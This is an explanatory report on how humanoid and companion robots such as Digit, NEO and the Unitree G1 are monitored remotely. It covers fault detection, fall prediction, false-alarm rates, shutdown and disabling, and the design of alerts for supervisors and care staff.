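# Remote alerts, remote shutdown and welfare monitoring of humanoid and companion robots

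## Which robots are watched from afar, by whom and for what

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, with a head, two arms, and either legs or a wheeled base. A companion robot is one that people keep for conversation, company or care, whether or not it looks human. Many current models of both kinds stay connected, by Wi-Fi or a mobile network, to the company that made them or the business that deployed them. The robot uses this link to send telemetry, or data about its own state or surroundings, and people at the other end can reply with advice, new software or a command to stop. Looking after a robot remotely means noticing a problem, alerting someone who can act, stopping the robot, keeping it out of use if necessary, and returning it to service after repair.

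### A warehouse robot, a home robot and a companion

At a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia, the two-legged robot Digit lifts plastic storage boxes, or totes, off small mobile robots and sets them on a conveyor. Its maker, Agility Robotics of Salem, Oregon, reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there since June 2024 (Agility Robotics, 2026). *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), an analysis for investors, reports that Agility's own slides list three robots at GXO. Agility's cloud service, Agility Arc, coordinates the work, and in 2025 Agility added remote monitoring, support and maintenance to it. Workers in the aisle can also check Digit's battery level and its connection to Arc on displays on the robot's front and back.

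That connection can require work on the site. BMW improved 5G coverage and put up extra safety barriers at its South Carolina plant for a ten-month pilot of another humanoid, Figure 02, in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

NEO, made by 1X, is a humanoid for private homes, 168 cm tall and 30 kg in weight, with a knitted suit over a soft body. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that it would fold laundry, tidy shelves and open the door to guests. According to 1X's order page, *NEO*, the owner can monitor it through a phone app, and lit rings where its ears would be show its battery level and whether it is paying attention. For a chore NEO has not learned, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely. It is unclear how many homes have one. A Californian factory is already building the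 robots, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, but in October 2026 Market Business News still described the deliveries as company plans.

The start-up Tau Robotics cleans homes in San Francisco with eight adapted G1 humanoids from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. People steer the robots in real time, watching through the onboard cameras. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* (2026) reports that the company had completed almost 100 cleanings in about 160 hours.

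Realbotix's Series 1 Tabletop is a desktop companion robot with a silicone face, weighing about 11 kg. The company offers it for one-to-one education, therapy and personal wellness. It cannot walk or carry anything, so a fault is less likely to knock someone over than to cut off a conversation someone was relying on. Realbotix plans a first run of 225, for delivery in the second half of 2027. Larger companions are also coming to market. In June 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH unveiled lifelike humanoids that can recognise and reproduce more than 20 emotional expressions and states, and Eastern Eye (2026) reports that developers are preparing robots for elderly care and childcare.

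### How many there are

Counts of humanoids differ by a factor of two. China's industry ministry says the country produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects over 100,000 for the full year (Global Times, 2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, China Economic Net, 2026) quotes the head of an industry body, who gave a similar number for shipments and said it was 97 percent of the world total.

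Research firms count far fewer. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the same six months, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). That firm also gives China 97 percent, so the sources differ only on the number of robots. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives 22,000 for the half-year and forecasts just over 50,000 for the whole of 2026, about half the ministry's number. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports the firm's newest count, from 4 December, of more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 for the year so far. Different definitions of a humanoid might explain part of the gap. Robots built but not yet sold might also explain part of it, but not for the industry body's figure, which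 is for shipments too.

Growth is steep by any of these counts. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, puts Chinese production for all of 2025 at 12,800.

Most of the robots are used for entertainment, research and producing training data, rather than on production lines or in homes. Counterpoint Research assigned more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 to these uses, about 19 percent to service and guidance, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehousing. Manufacturing and warehousing together received about 4,000 robots. Service roles then accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, and the manufacturer AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year. Theme parks are a difficult setting for remote care because nearly everyone near a robot there has no app for it, no training and no idea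 whom to call.

A shipped robot may also be sitting unused. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that the number working is in the low thousands. Nexithon Technologies, which reports Zhou's estimate, adds that nobody publishes uptime or the share of tasks that need a person. Those two figures would show how much remote care the robots need.

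### Sale, subscription and robots as a service

How much control a manufacturer keeps after delivery depends partly on who owns the robot. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) summarises a filing with the US securities regulator in which Agility offers two sets of terms for its coming Digit 5. A customer can buy the robot for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Or the customer can take it as a service for about $8,500 a month, plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Agility then remains the owner, and the monthly price covers the robot, its software and its upkeep. Over five years, buying costs about $400,000 and the service about $535,000.

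Even a customer who buys the robot outright pays Agility about $180,000 over those five years for software and maintenance, nearly as much as the robot itself. The customer owns the robot, but the manufacturer keeps much of the information about its condition and the means of changing its software. This dependence is plainer with Realbotix's companion robot, which costs $11,950 and can't be operated without a subscription to the company's configuration app, from $19.99 a month.

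Households can also subscribe to the robot itself. NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month, so a subscriber would pay the purchase price in a little over forty months. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the monthly option as a subscription "to use the Robot", which suggests that 1X remains the owner, though the details are left to a later contract. Even buyers may use NEO only for personal, domestic purposes and may not resell it.

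Businesses seem to be moving towards the service model. GXO plans to use it to take up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from the manufacturer Apptronik over four years, if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). A manufacturer that still owns its robots has a financial stake in their condition, and so a strong reason to monitor them. Unitree and AgiBot are promoting the model in China, where Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* anticipates separate platforms that will manage and maintain leased robots. An alert might then go first to a company that neither built the robot nor uses it.

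### The people in the chain, and the trouble with "operator"

The manufacturer makes the robot and usually also runs its cloud service and software updates. The deployer is the business or institution that puts the robot to work, sometimes with the help of an integrator who fits it to the site. The supervisor receives the robot's alerts and should act on them. A remote operator sees through the robot's sensors and drives it from another place. The user is the person the robot serves directly, and a bystander is anyone nearby who neither bought it nor controls it.

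One person can fill several of these roles. A householder with a NEO is its buyer, user and supervisor, so the robot's supervisor is usually asleep at night. In a care home, the roles are split. The home signs the contract, a nurse carries the phone that receives the alerts, and the resident, who depends on the robot most, may have had no say in these arrangements.

Documents about robots rarely keep to these terms, and "operator" causes the most confusion. In the law firm Foley & Lardner's *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can’t Ignore with Humanoid Robots*, the "facility operator" is the business responsible for safety on the site, which is the deployer. TecnoAndroid uses the word for the people who steer Tau's cleaning robots. At the Swiss company Embodied AI (2026), the operator controls a new factory robot for its first weeks and then stays available for situations the robot has not met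 before, so the same person goes from being a driver to being close to a supervisor. Nexithon Technologies applies the term to both Agility and GXO in one article. China's proposed ethics standard for humanoids, which would define each party's responsibilities, lists operators separately from developers and manufacturers.

If a contract requires "the operator" to answer alerts within ten minutes, that could mean the warehouse company, a driver in another city or a technician on the night shift. Foley & Lardner warns that few current contracts explicitly commit robot suppliers to response times or to an agreed process for escalating problems.

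### Alerting, stopping, disabling and isolating

People use "shut it down" to mean several acts, which differ in what the robot can still do afterwards and whether someone has to be next to it to carry them out.

| Act | What it does | From a distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting | Tells a person that a fault or a dangerous situation needs attention | Yes |
| Stopping | Ends the robot's present movement and leaves it usable | Yes, while the connection holds |
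| Disabling | Keeps the robot, or some of its functions, from working until someone lifts the measure | Yes |
| Isolating from power | Physically separates the machine from its energy, so that it cannot start while someone works on it | No |

An alert by itself stops nothing; the robot may keep walking while a phone buzzes in an empty office. Nor does stopping have to wait for the network. A person nearby can press an emergency stop, and Digit has one button on its body and another on a wireless handheld controller. The robot's own safety system can also start a protective stop when a reading crosses a limit. (A robot that balances on two legs may fall if it loses power at once, so the way it stops needs as much care as the decision to stop it.)

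A stopped robot can move again on the next command, whereas a disabled one should stay out of use until someone with the authority to do so releases it. But a disabled robot may still have a charged battery, so a technician with a hand inside its knee would be relying on software, and on whoever else has access to that software, to keep the joint still. Repair therefore requires isolating the robot from its power source, which someone has to do in person.

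### Whose welfare?

"Welfare monitoring" of a robot can mean three things. Usually it means monitoring the machine's condition, such as its battery, temperatures, worn joints or a lost connection. Nearly all the telemetry a manufacturer collects for maintenance is about this condition.

Welfare can also mean the wellbeing of the person who relies on the robot. A 2025 review in the journal *Geriatric Nursing*, described by Market Business News, covered 41 studies of robots that offered older people emotional support, physical assistance or help with managing their health. The reviewers found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety. If the benefits are real, users lose them when a robot is taken away for repair, and the robot's readings won't show that loss. Attachment can also do harm, and the Chinese proposal would bar robots from encouraging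 emotional dependence.

The last meaning is the robot's own welfare, if it has any, which depends on whether it has experiences that can go well or badly for it. Maintenance data cannot settle this. A sensor reading of 90°C in a joint, for example, is not evidence that the heat hurts. Product design and marketing make it harder to distinguish a robot's mechanical state from any feelings it might have. 1X calls the lights that show battery charge, among other things, "Emotive Ear Rings", and Realbotix's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, says its robots "think, decide, and interact independently". A face that looks distressed could reflect a low battery or a line of scripted conversation. Whether it could ever reflect distress is a question for philosophy and the science of consciousness, but the supervisor has to deal with a low battery whatever the answer.

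### An invented case, from fault to repair

In this invented example, a care home leases a two-legged humanoid that carries supper trays and chats with the residents. At 19:40 one evening, a worn bearing heats the robot's left knee past the manufacturer's temperature limit. Its safety system starts a protective stop. The robot puts down its tray, lowers itself onto a bench in the corridor and switches off its leg motors. It is now in a safe state, a posture in which it endangers nobody.

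An alert goes to the nurse on duty and to the manufacturer's support desk, with the robot's location and the words "left knee overheating, do not touch". The nurse is lifting a resident out of a bath and does not answer. Three minutes later the system contacts a second carer, who finds an elderly man trying to help the robot up. The carer leads him away, brings him his supper and confirms by phone that someone is now in charge.

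An engineer at the support desk reviews the telemetry and disables walking over the network, but leaves speech and charging on. Nobody at the home can reverse this from the app, so the carer tells the residents that the robot will be sitting down until tomorrow.

In the morning a technician removes the battery and locks its compartment before opening the knee. Once the technician has fitted a new bearing and put the battery back, the engineer re-enables the robot for a trial. The robot walks up and down an empty dining room for twenty minutes while the engineer monitors the knee's temperature remotely. The temperature stays within its limit, and the home's manager agrees to have the robot back in the corridor for lunch. The log shows that the knee had run a little hotter on each of the four previous evenings, and the manager asks the manufacturer why no alert went out.

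## Detecting damage and malfunction

It is easy to measure a robot's temperature but harder to decide which readings need a person's attention, because a test sensitive enough to catch every fault will also flag healthy robots, which someone then has to check.

### What a humanoid measures about itself

Most of the readings come from the joints. The Unitree G1 has 29 motorised joints, and according to Unitree's developer documentation, each motor sends back its position, speed, acceleration, estimated torque, voltage, a status code and two temperatures, one at the surface and one in the windings. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures the body's acceleration and rotation, and the battery and onboard computers also send readings.

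| Signal | Fault it can reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature and current | Worn bearing, jammed joint, failing motor | Heavy load, warm room, long run |
| Disagreement between a joint's encoders | Stripped gear, faulty encoder | Poor calibration |
| Inertial sensor | Fall, blow, loose mounting | A jump or a step down |
| Foot contact | Slip, failed force sensor | Soft carpet |
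| Battery cell voltage and temperature | Ageing or damaged cell, short circuit | Cold, or a sudden heavy load |
| Processor load | Program stuck in a loop | A demanding task |
| Missing or old sensor data | Broken cable, dead sensor | Brief congestion on the robot's network |
| Serial numbers and chip checks | Swapped part, tampering | An authorised repair |

Overheating can also stop an undamaged robot. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) entered a G1 in running races in Beijing in August 2026, as they report in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*. In early trials, the robot's firmware switched off the overheated motors after about 50 metres, and it fell over with nothing broken.

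Software also affects how hot a robot runs. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a four-legged robot on wheels reached 84°C after 34 minutes under the manufacturer's control software and stopped. With the researchers' software, it levelled off at around 60°C. If a fleet suddenly runs hotter, the cause may be a bad software update rather than a faulty batch of motors.

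An encoder measures the angle of a shaft. Unitree's fault table for the G1 lists codes for two encoders on a motor's rotor and one on the output, the side that moves the limb. The rotor angle divided by the gear ratio should equal the output angle. If the rotor has turned far enough to bend the knee by 20 degrees but the output has moved only 3 degrees, a gear has probably failed.

A position reading alone is not enough to detect damage. *G1's hardware malfunctioning, mostly on arms*, a user's post on a robot dealer's forum, describes a G1 after repeated collisions. One wrist no longer went where the software sent it, apparently because of a broken gear, yet the software still received its position. The other wrist kept producing the error "winding overheated", and the whole arm often switched off.

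Some humanoids detect contact with the ground using force sensors, and others infer it from the movement of their legs. Inami's team found that the G1's built-in speed estimate showed the robot moving backwards during part of every running step, probably because the software still treated a foot as planted after it had left the ground. The estimate put the robot's average running speed at about 1 m/s, but it ran its 1500-metre race at more than 3 m/s.

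Batteries need to be monitored cell by cell, because if one cell in a 48-volt pack of thirteen drops by half a volt, the total changes by only 1 percent. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026), which sells battery testing, warns that a humanoid's pack can hold many times the 1 kWh at which some standards start to treat a battery as large. It also warns that knocks, spills and manufacturing defects can all lead to fires. Some packs display their own faults. The battery lights on Unitree's Go1 quadruped, for example, flash codes for a short circuit or an overcharge (Trossen Robotics, *Troubleshooting*), but only someone at the charger will see them.

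The computers also need monitoring. AgiBot's *7.4 Fault Diagnosis Section*, from the manual for its A3 humanoid, lists persistently high use of system resources alongside joint overheating, sensor failures and low battery. Missing data can be harder to spot than bad data. A dead sensor may leave its last value in memory, so a joint that has read exactly 41°C for an hour may appear normal even though no new data is arriving. Rainbow Robotics therefore includes information on how recent the force readings from its two-armed RB-Y1 are, and the G1 has timeout codes for its IMU, motors and battery.

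Evidence of a blow or tampering is mostly indirect, and Unitree's table has no code for either. A blow should produce a spike in the IMU readings and an unexplained torque in the nearest joints. Codes for a serial-number error or a failed chip validation could mean someone has swapped a part.

### Fixed limits

The simplest test compares a sensor reading with a fixed limit. Inami and colleagues had seen the G1's firmware cut off the motors when one motor's driver electronics reached 130°C, which would probably make a running robot fall, so they set two lower limits in their own software. Above 120°C, the software lowered the robot's top speed towards 2 m/s over four seconds. At 127°C, it would order a stop. In the 100-metre race, the hottest driver passed 120°C after 22 seconds, the robot slowed down, and the temperature peaked at 123°C. In the 1500 metres, the temperature rose to 119°C over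 nearly eight minutes, so the software never intervened.

Fixed limits are quick, need little computing power and are easy to explain to a technician. They are also why there was no alert in the care home. A temperature limit has to be higher than the hottest normal reading, which comes after hours of work in a warm corridor, so a joint can get worse for days without reaching it.

Owners may not know the temperature at which their robot stops. Unitree does not disclose this limit for the Go2-W, but the researchers inferred from experience that the robot stops when a motor reaches about 85°C. This figure isn't comparable to the G1's 130°C, which is the temperature of the electronics that power a motor.

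### Residuals

A better test takes account of what the robot is doing. A model predicts what the reading should be at this moment, and the monitor tests the gap between the two, which engineers call the residual:

r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t), with an alarm when |r(t)| > kσ

Here y is the measured value, ŷ the predicted one, and σ the usual spread of the residual on a healthy robot. The engineer chooses k, and a larger k gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

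For the torque in a joint, the prediction comes from the mechanics of the body:

τ̂ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + τ_f

The letter q stands for the joint angles, and the dots for their speed and acceleration. The four terms are the torques needed to accelerate the limbs, counter the forces that moving limbs exert on one another, hold the body up against gravity, and overcome normal friction.

Suppose a knee motor should need 40 newton-metres to lift the robot off a bench, but it delivers 58. The residual is 18 newton-metres. If σ is 4 newton-metres on healthy robots, the reading is 4.5σ from the prediction, so a monitor with k = 4 raises an alarm, while one with a fixed limit of 90 newton-metres would not.

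The extra torque might come from a worn bearing, a heavier tray, or a resident leaning on the robot's shoulder. Bearing friction stays in one joint and recurs with every step, whereas a load affects several joints and its effect disappears when it is removed. The model can drift too. Inami's team allowed for the possibility that a hot motor gives less torque for the same current, in which case a torque estimate based on current would be too high in the very joints that have a problem.

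A simple model is often enough. The right knee's temperature predicts the left knee's fairly well, because both knees carry the same body through the same corridor. If the monitor had compared the two, a gap of a few degrees on four consecutive evenings would have justified booking a technician before the robot had to be taken in for repair.

### Learned detectors

Without an accurate model of the robot, recordings of healthy operation can replace one. In *Learning-Based Fault Detection for Legged Robots in Remote Dynamic Environments*, Stewart-Height, Jahagirdar and Matni (2026) tried this on Minitaur, a four-legged robot, with data from 170 trials in which it hopped along either intact or with one leg not working.

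The team used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. This one compressed four readings from a leg (position, speed and the current in two hip motors) into two numbers. The team trained it only on readings from the intact robot, so it reconstructed healthy readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The alarm went off when the reconstruction error exceeded μ + xσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the error on the training data and x is a multiplier the team chose by experiment.

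The detector flagged 99.9 percent of samples from a robot missing its left front leg and 96.9 percent from one missing its right. A missing leg is about the most severe fault a leg can have, so the detector may not catch smaller faults as reliably. It also flagged 15.6 and 17.5 percent of the healthy samples. The team had set x to favour catching damage, but at 60 samples a second, a healthy Minitaur would cause about ten false alarms every second. The detector's output needs averaging over time before it can be used to trigger alerts.

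An autoencoder flags anything unfamiliar and leaves a person to work out the cause, while a classifier names the fault but can only choose from a list. The list is short in research on legged robots. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) finds that most of this work deals with joints that lock and motors that lose some or all of their power. Researchers train these classifiers in simulation, where they know which motor they have disabled. The network in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) receives a short history of readings, because a single reading does not always identify a failed motor.

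Classifiers can detect faults very quickly. The one in *FT-WBC* (2026), for a legged robot with an arm, identified which of twelve joints had failed about 0.05 seconds after the researchers introduced the fault. Speed is not much help in detecting a bearing that wears slowly.

### Predicting a fall

Speed matters most when the robot is about to fall. AgiBot recommends reading the A3's list of alerts no more than once every five seconds, to limit the load on the processor. A fall takes much less time than that, so fall prediction has to run on the robot.

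In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) studied fall prediction in Digit, the robot that moves totes at GXO, while it stood still. In simulation, they pushed it from behind, either sharply or with slowly growing force. A neural network predicted whether the robot would fall from the last ten sets of readings, which covered about a quarter of a second. Over 200 trials, it gave an average of 1.17 seconds' warning with no false alarms. Switching to a recovery controller when the warning came prevented 97 percent of falls.

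The researchers then pushed the robot from other directions. The false-positive rate rose to 8 percent overall and 13 percent for pushes from the side, which the training data had not covered. Extra training on side pushes brought the rate back down to 0.3 percent or less, with about 1.2 seconds of warning. A predictor that looks perfect in tests can still make errors when someone bumps into the robot from a direction its developers did not try.

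The team also made 13 runs on the real robot but could not measure false alarms, because the recovery controller took over whenever the network predicted a fall, and nobody knows whether the robot would have stayed up without it. The same problem arises in maintenance, where replacing a suspect bearing makes it impossible to learn how long it would have lasted.

Walking is harder than standing. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, traced the falls of a G1 to six causes: noisy sensors, outside forces, slips, trips, delays in the control system, and differences between the real robot and the one its controller had trained on. They reproduced these in 81,920 simulated runs. To train the predictor, they labelled the first two thirds of each run as safe and the last moments before impact as falling, and left out the doubtful stretch in between. Making the "falling" part longer gave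 earlier warnings and more false ones:

| Final stretch labelled as falling | Stable moments wrongly flagged | Average warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |

The predictor runs 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour, so even an error rate of 0.06 percent would produce 108 false flags an hour. The number in a quiet corridor should be far lower, because false flags tend to come in bursts and the simulated runs were full of shoves and trips. Meng and colleagues had no false alarms in their push tests on the real G1. Still, the error rate per prediction is a poor guide to how often a robot would throw itself to the floor for no reason during a working day.

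In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the network predict whether the robot can carry on under its present controller for the next second without falling, instead of whether the run will eventually end in a fall. On simulated front flips by a G1, the network predicted 91.7 percent of falls, with an average warning of 0.42 seconds and no false alarms. SafeFall-type predictors retrained on the same flips predicted 79 to 86 percent and gave 0.21 to 0.32 seconds of warning.

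The team then tested the predictor on 13 side flips by a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, and it correctly classified all eight successes and all five failures. That is encouraging, but a predictor with a false-alarm rate of around 30 percent could still get through eight successful flips without a false alarm. All three groups provoked falls or chose risky manoeuvres, which is sensible for studying falls. Months of routine work would be a much harder test, because nearly every alarm would be false.

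### From a finding to a severity level

Each finding needs a severity level before anyone can decide how urgently to respond. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source software framework whose diagnostic messages have four levels: OK, WARN, ERROR and STALE. STALE means that no recent data has arrived, so that a monitor does not treat missing data as OK. AgiBot's scale for the A3, which corresponds only roughly to the ROS levels, has seven main levels, from H1 for irreversible damage that ends the robot's work to H7 for normal events.

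| ROS level | Meaning | Example for the left knee | Nearest AgiBot levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK | Normal | As warm as the right knee | H7 |
| WARN | Working, but needs attention | Warmer than the right knee four evenings running | H4, H5 |
| ERROR | Not working properly | Past the temperature limit | H1, H2, H3 |
| STALE | No recent data | Temperature readings have stopped | No separate level |

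AgiBot's descriptions of levels H2, H3 and H4 all mention a risk of falling, so a supervisor who asked to hear only about the top two levels could miss some of those warnings. AgiBot's sample alert, code A2000003, reads "Emergency Stop Triggered" but belongs to a category within H5 described as "No notification". The system does not class a pressed button as a fault, but a care home would want to know about it because someone presumably had a reason to press it.

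The level may also measure something other than damage. On the A2, another of its humanoids, AgiBot sets the level by the most urgent fallback action the robot has to take. The wording users see can be vaguer than the diagnosis. For example, AgiBot says a severe delay in IMU messages may appear in the app as "system abnormality". A nurse doesn't have to deal with jargon, but has little to tell the support desk unless the code is shown too.

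Unitree's codes for the G1 name the fault but don't indicate how serious it is. Each code corresponds to one binary digit, so a single number can represent several faults. For instance, the motor code 0x210 would combine an overheated chip (0x10) with overheated windings (0x200).

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a manufacturer runs an automatic check on each of 200 robots every hour for 16 hours a day, which makes 3,200 checks a day. Suppose also that one check in 2,000 is of a robot with a fault, and that the test catches 95 percent of faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy robots.

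- Real faults: 3,200 ÷ 2,000 = 1.6 a day, of which the test catches about 1.5.
- False alarms: 1 percent of the other 3,198 checks, or about 32 a day.

Only about one alert in 22 is real. The test wrongly flags just 1 percent of healthy robots, but there are so many healthy robots that these false alarms make up nearly all the alerts. At ten minutes each, the support desk would spend more than five hours a day on them, and staff might well start closing them unread.

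The figure of one fault in 2,000 checks is invented, and there is little public data to replace it because humanoid companies do not publish uptime. In one of the few public counts, from the Beijing races, seven of the 35 robots entered for the 1500 metres finished, and Inami's G1 completed three of its four races. But those teams were running their machines close to the limit, with no restarts allowed, and a robot carrying supper trays should do much better. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists average repair time among the factors that determine whether humanoids can give reliable service, and buyers would like to see that figure too.

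The same test is much more useful where faults are common. If one robot in 50 has damage after a fall, about two in three alerts from a check made right after a fall will be correct.

The simplest way to improve routine checks is to require two positive results in a row before sending an alert. If the errors are independent, this cuts false alarms from 32 a day to about one every three days and still catches 1.4 of the 1.6 real faults, though it delays alerts by an hour. Repeating the check after a minute would be quicker, but the errors are then less likely to be independent, because whatever caused the first error, such as a radiator next to the robot, is probably still there.

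Another improvement is to require two different signals to agree, such as a high temperature and a large torque residual. If each is as good as the original test and their errors are unrelated, the results are the same as for two checks, without the fixed wait. But the alert has to wait for the slower signal. A rubbing bearing, for example, needs more torque immediately but may take minutes to heat up. The rule also misses faults that appear in only one signal, such as a stripped gear that never gets hot.

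*Nori A3* (2026) describes a low-cost robot with two arms on a mobile base. Its software declares a motor stalled only when the current is high and the position does not change over fifteen control loops. At 50 loops a second, that would take 0.3 seconds, which is fast enough for a motor that is slowly heating up but would be much too slow for a fall predictor with 0.41 seconds of warning.

The confirmation required before acting should depend on the consequences of a mistake. One signal ought to be enough when a battery cell is heating rapidly, because a false alarm puts the robot out of use for an evening, while a missed fault could cause a fire.

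Duplicate alerts are easier to get rid of. Boston Dynamics' *Faults* asks developers who work with its four-legged robot Spot to raise a single fault per problem so that duplicates don't hide other problems.

### What self-monitoring misses

A robot in perfect mechanical condition can still carry a supper tray to the wrong room. Its joint readings will all be normal because each joint moved as the software commanded.

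When Inami's G1 started up for its 400-metre semifinal, the team noticed that its lane-line detection looked wrong but had no time to fix it. The robot ran diagonally across its lane and fell after about five seconds. One guess is that a fall in morning practice had bent the camera mount, but the team could not verify this because the run left no log. If the mount was bent, the camera and motors may all have been working, with the camera slightly tilted. Before the next race, the team began using the camera's inertial sensor to correct for tilt.

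Catching a robot's wrong actions requires checking their results. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a soldering robot that uses cameras to check for motors of the wrong size, missing cables and failed solder joints. The researchers measured how well these checks worked in later stress tests because the system was not active during the factory run. A factory can specify what a good solder joint looks like, but nobody has written equivalent criteria for a companion robot's evening of conversation with an 85-year-old.

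Sensors also miss some physical damage. UBTECH's *Walker S2 Product Manual*, for an industrial humanoid, tells owners to look and feel for cracks, check the screws at the joints, listen for a scraping fan and stop using any battery with obvious damage. These checks won't find everything, because some defects inside a battery show up only on an X-ray scan, according to Exponent.

The monitoring software also depends on the robot's own computer and power supply. If either fails completely, the software can't run tests or send alerts. Someone elsewhere then has to notice the failure, usually because the robot's heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals, has stopped arriving.

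## Getting the alert to someone who can act

An alert works only if someone who understands it is free to respond, so the person who receives it needs a backup for when they can't go. The care home's robot correctly detected its hot knee, and the alert reached the right phone, but nobody came for three minutes because the nurse was lifting a resident out of a bath.

### Where an alert can appear

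An alert can appear in as many as five places, each with its own audience.

| Where it appears | Who receives it | What it should convey | What is lost if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights, sound and speech on the robot | Anyone nearby | That the robot has stopped, whether to keep away, whom to call | The warning to bystanders, who may try to lift it |
| Local controller, such as a tablet | The person in charge on the spot | Fault code, posture, whether it is safe to approach | The fastest informed response |
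| User's app | A householder or carer | The fault in plain words, the place, what to do | The user learns of the fault by finding the robot |
| Deployer's fleet console | The supervisor | Unit, place, severity, who is dealing with it | Cover for an absent colleague, and any sign that ten robots share a fault |
| Manufacturer's support desk | An engineer | Fault codes, recent telemetry, action already taken | Diagnosis and remote help |

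Signals on the robot's body, such as lights and speech, need no network, and they are the only alerts a bystander gets. Lights need explaining, though. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide*, a blinking orange light on the four-legged Spot means a serious error or a perception fault, which a visitor is unlikely to guess. A spoken sentence is clearer, but a deaf resident may not hear it, so a care-home robot needs both. If the robot's computer has failed and it can produce neither, a bystander could still call a phone number printed on its back.

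With some robots, a person has to report the fault. UBTECH's *Walker S2 Product Manual* instructs owners to note what the screen shows, where any odd noise comes from and when the fault occurred, and then contact the company's service team. The robot connects to Wi-Fi, but the manual describes no alert over the network. Relying on a person can work in a factory, where UBTECH requires trained staff to run the robot. In a home, a robot that broke down while its owners were on holiday could go unnoticed until they returned.

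### What the message should contain

For the overheated knee, a full alert might read:

> Robot 7 is in the first-floor corridor by room 12. Its left knee is overheating and needs urgent attention. It stopped walking at 19:40 and is sitting on the bench with its leg motors off. One person is within two metres. Keep people away from the knee and do not lift the robot.

The alert has to include the unit and the location, or a carer will have to search the building. It also needs the robot's posture, which shows whether it could still fall, and the number of people nearby, which shows whether the carer should run. The carer doesn't need a picture of the corridor. The alert also has to include what the robot has already done, because a carer who thinks it is still walking may try to stop it by hand.

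The final instruction follows a practice from chemical plants and refineries. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands recommend that every alarm state its probable cause, the action to take and the consequence of doing nothing. They also argue that an alarm's priority should depend on what the person receiving it can still prevent and how soon they must act, rather than on how far a reading is from normal. A knee at 90°C is therefore less urgent when the robot is on its bench than when it is helping a resident out of a chair, even if the diagnosis assigns the same severity level to both.

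An alert also needs to show when the event happened and when the robot sent the message, because robots store messages while offline and send them later. Without the time of the event, a supervisor might respond to a fault that a colleague dealt with an hour ago.

### What Arc and Orbit report, and to whom

Agility Arc, the cloud service for Digit, combines alerts, troubleshooting and contact with customer support, according to its launch announcement (Agility Robotics, 2024). It also shows the customer each robot's status, its uptime and the average time between incidents. A picture on Agility's website shows a supervisor's view of one robot: "DIGIT 0024", battery at 18 percent, "Going to dock", automatic mode.

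At a conference in March 2026, two of the company's engineers presented *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Bogle and Corpuz, 2026), which describes the work behind that screen. They list an on-call rota, software that groups related alerts, and automatic paging of whoever is on duty. They put fast detection and repair ahead of preventing every failure, which seems right for machines that walk in and out of Wi-Fi coverage all day. But Agility does not say in its public descriptions which faults trigger a page, whether the person paged works for the warehouse or for Agility, or how quickly they have to respond. A customer would need those details in the contract.

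Orbit is Boston Dynamics' console for fleets of Spot robots, which many customers use to inspect industrial sites. It can show alerts on screen and send them by email. According to the company's *About Orbit (formerly Scout)*, an alert lists a title, time, the equipment concerned, severity and a status such as "open", and can automatically create a work order in the customer's maintenance system.

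These alerts are about the equipment that Spot inspects, however. Orbit can notify other software when Spot completes an inspection step and when a completed step finds something abnormal. *Boston Dynamics Spot, Stretch and Atlas*, by the workflow-software company Tallyfy, reports that the documentation still listed only those two events in October 2026. A hot pump can therefore trigger a work order automatically, but there is no such event for a hot motor in Spot's own leg. According to Boston Dynamics' documentation, Spot's own faults appear on the tablet and in the robot's status data. A deployer who realises that it is necessary could have a programmer write software that reads those data and pages someone.

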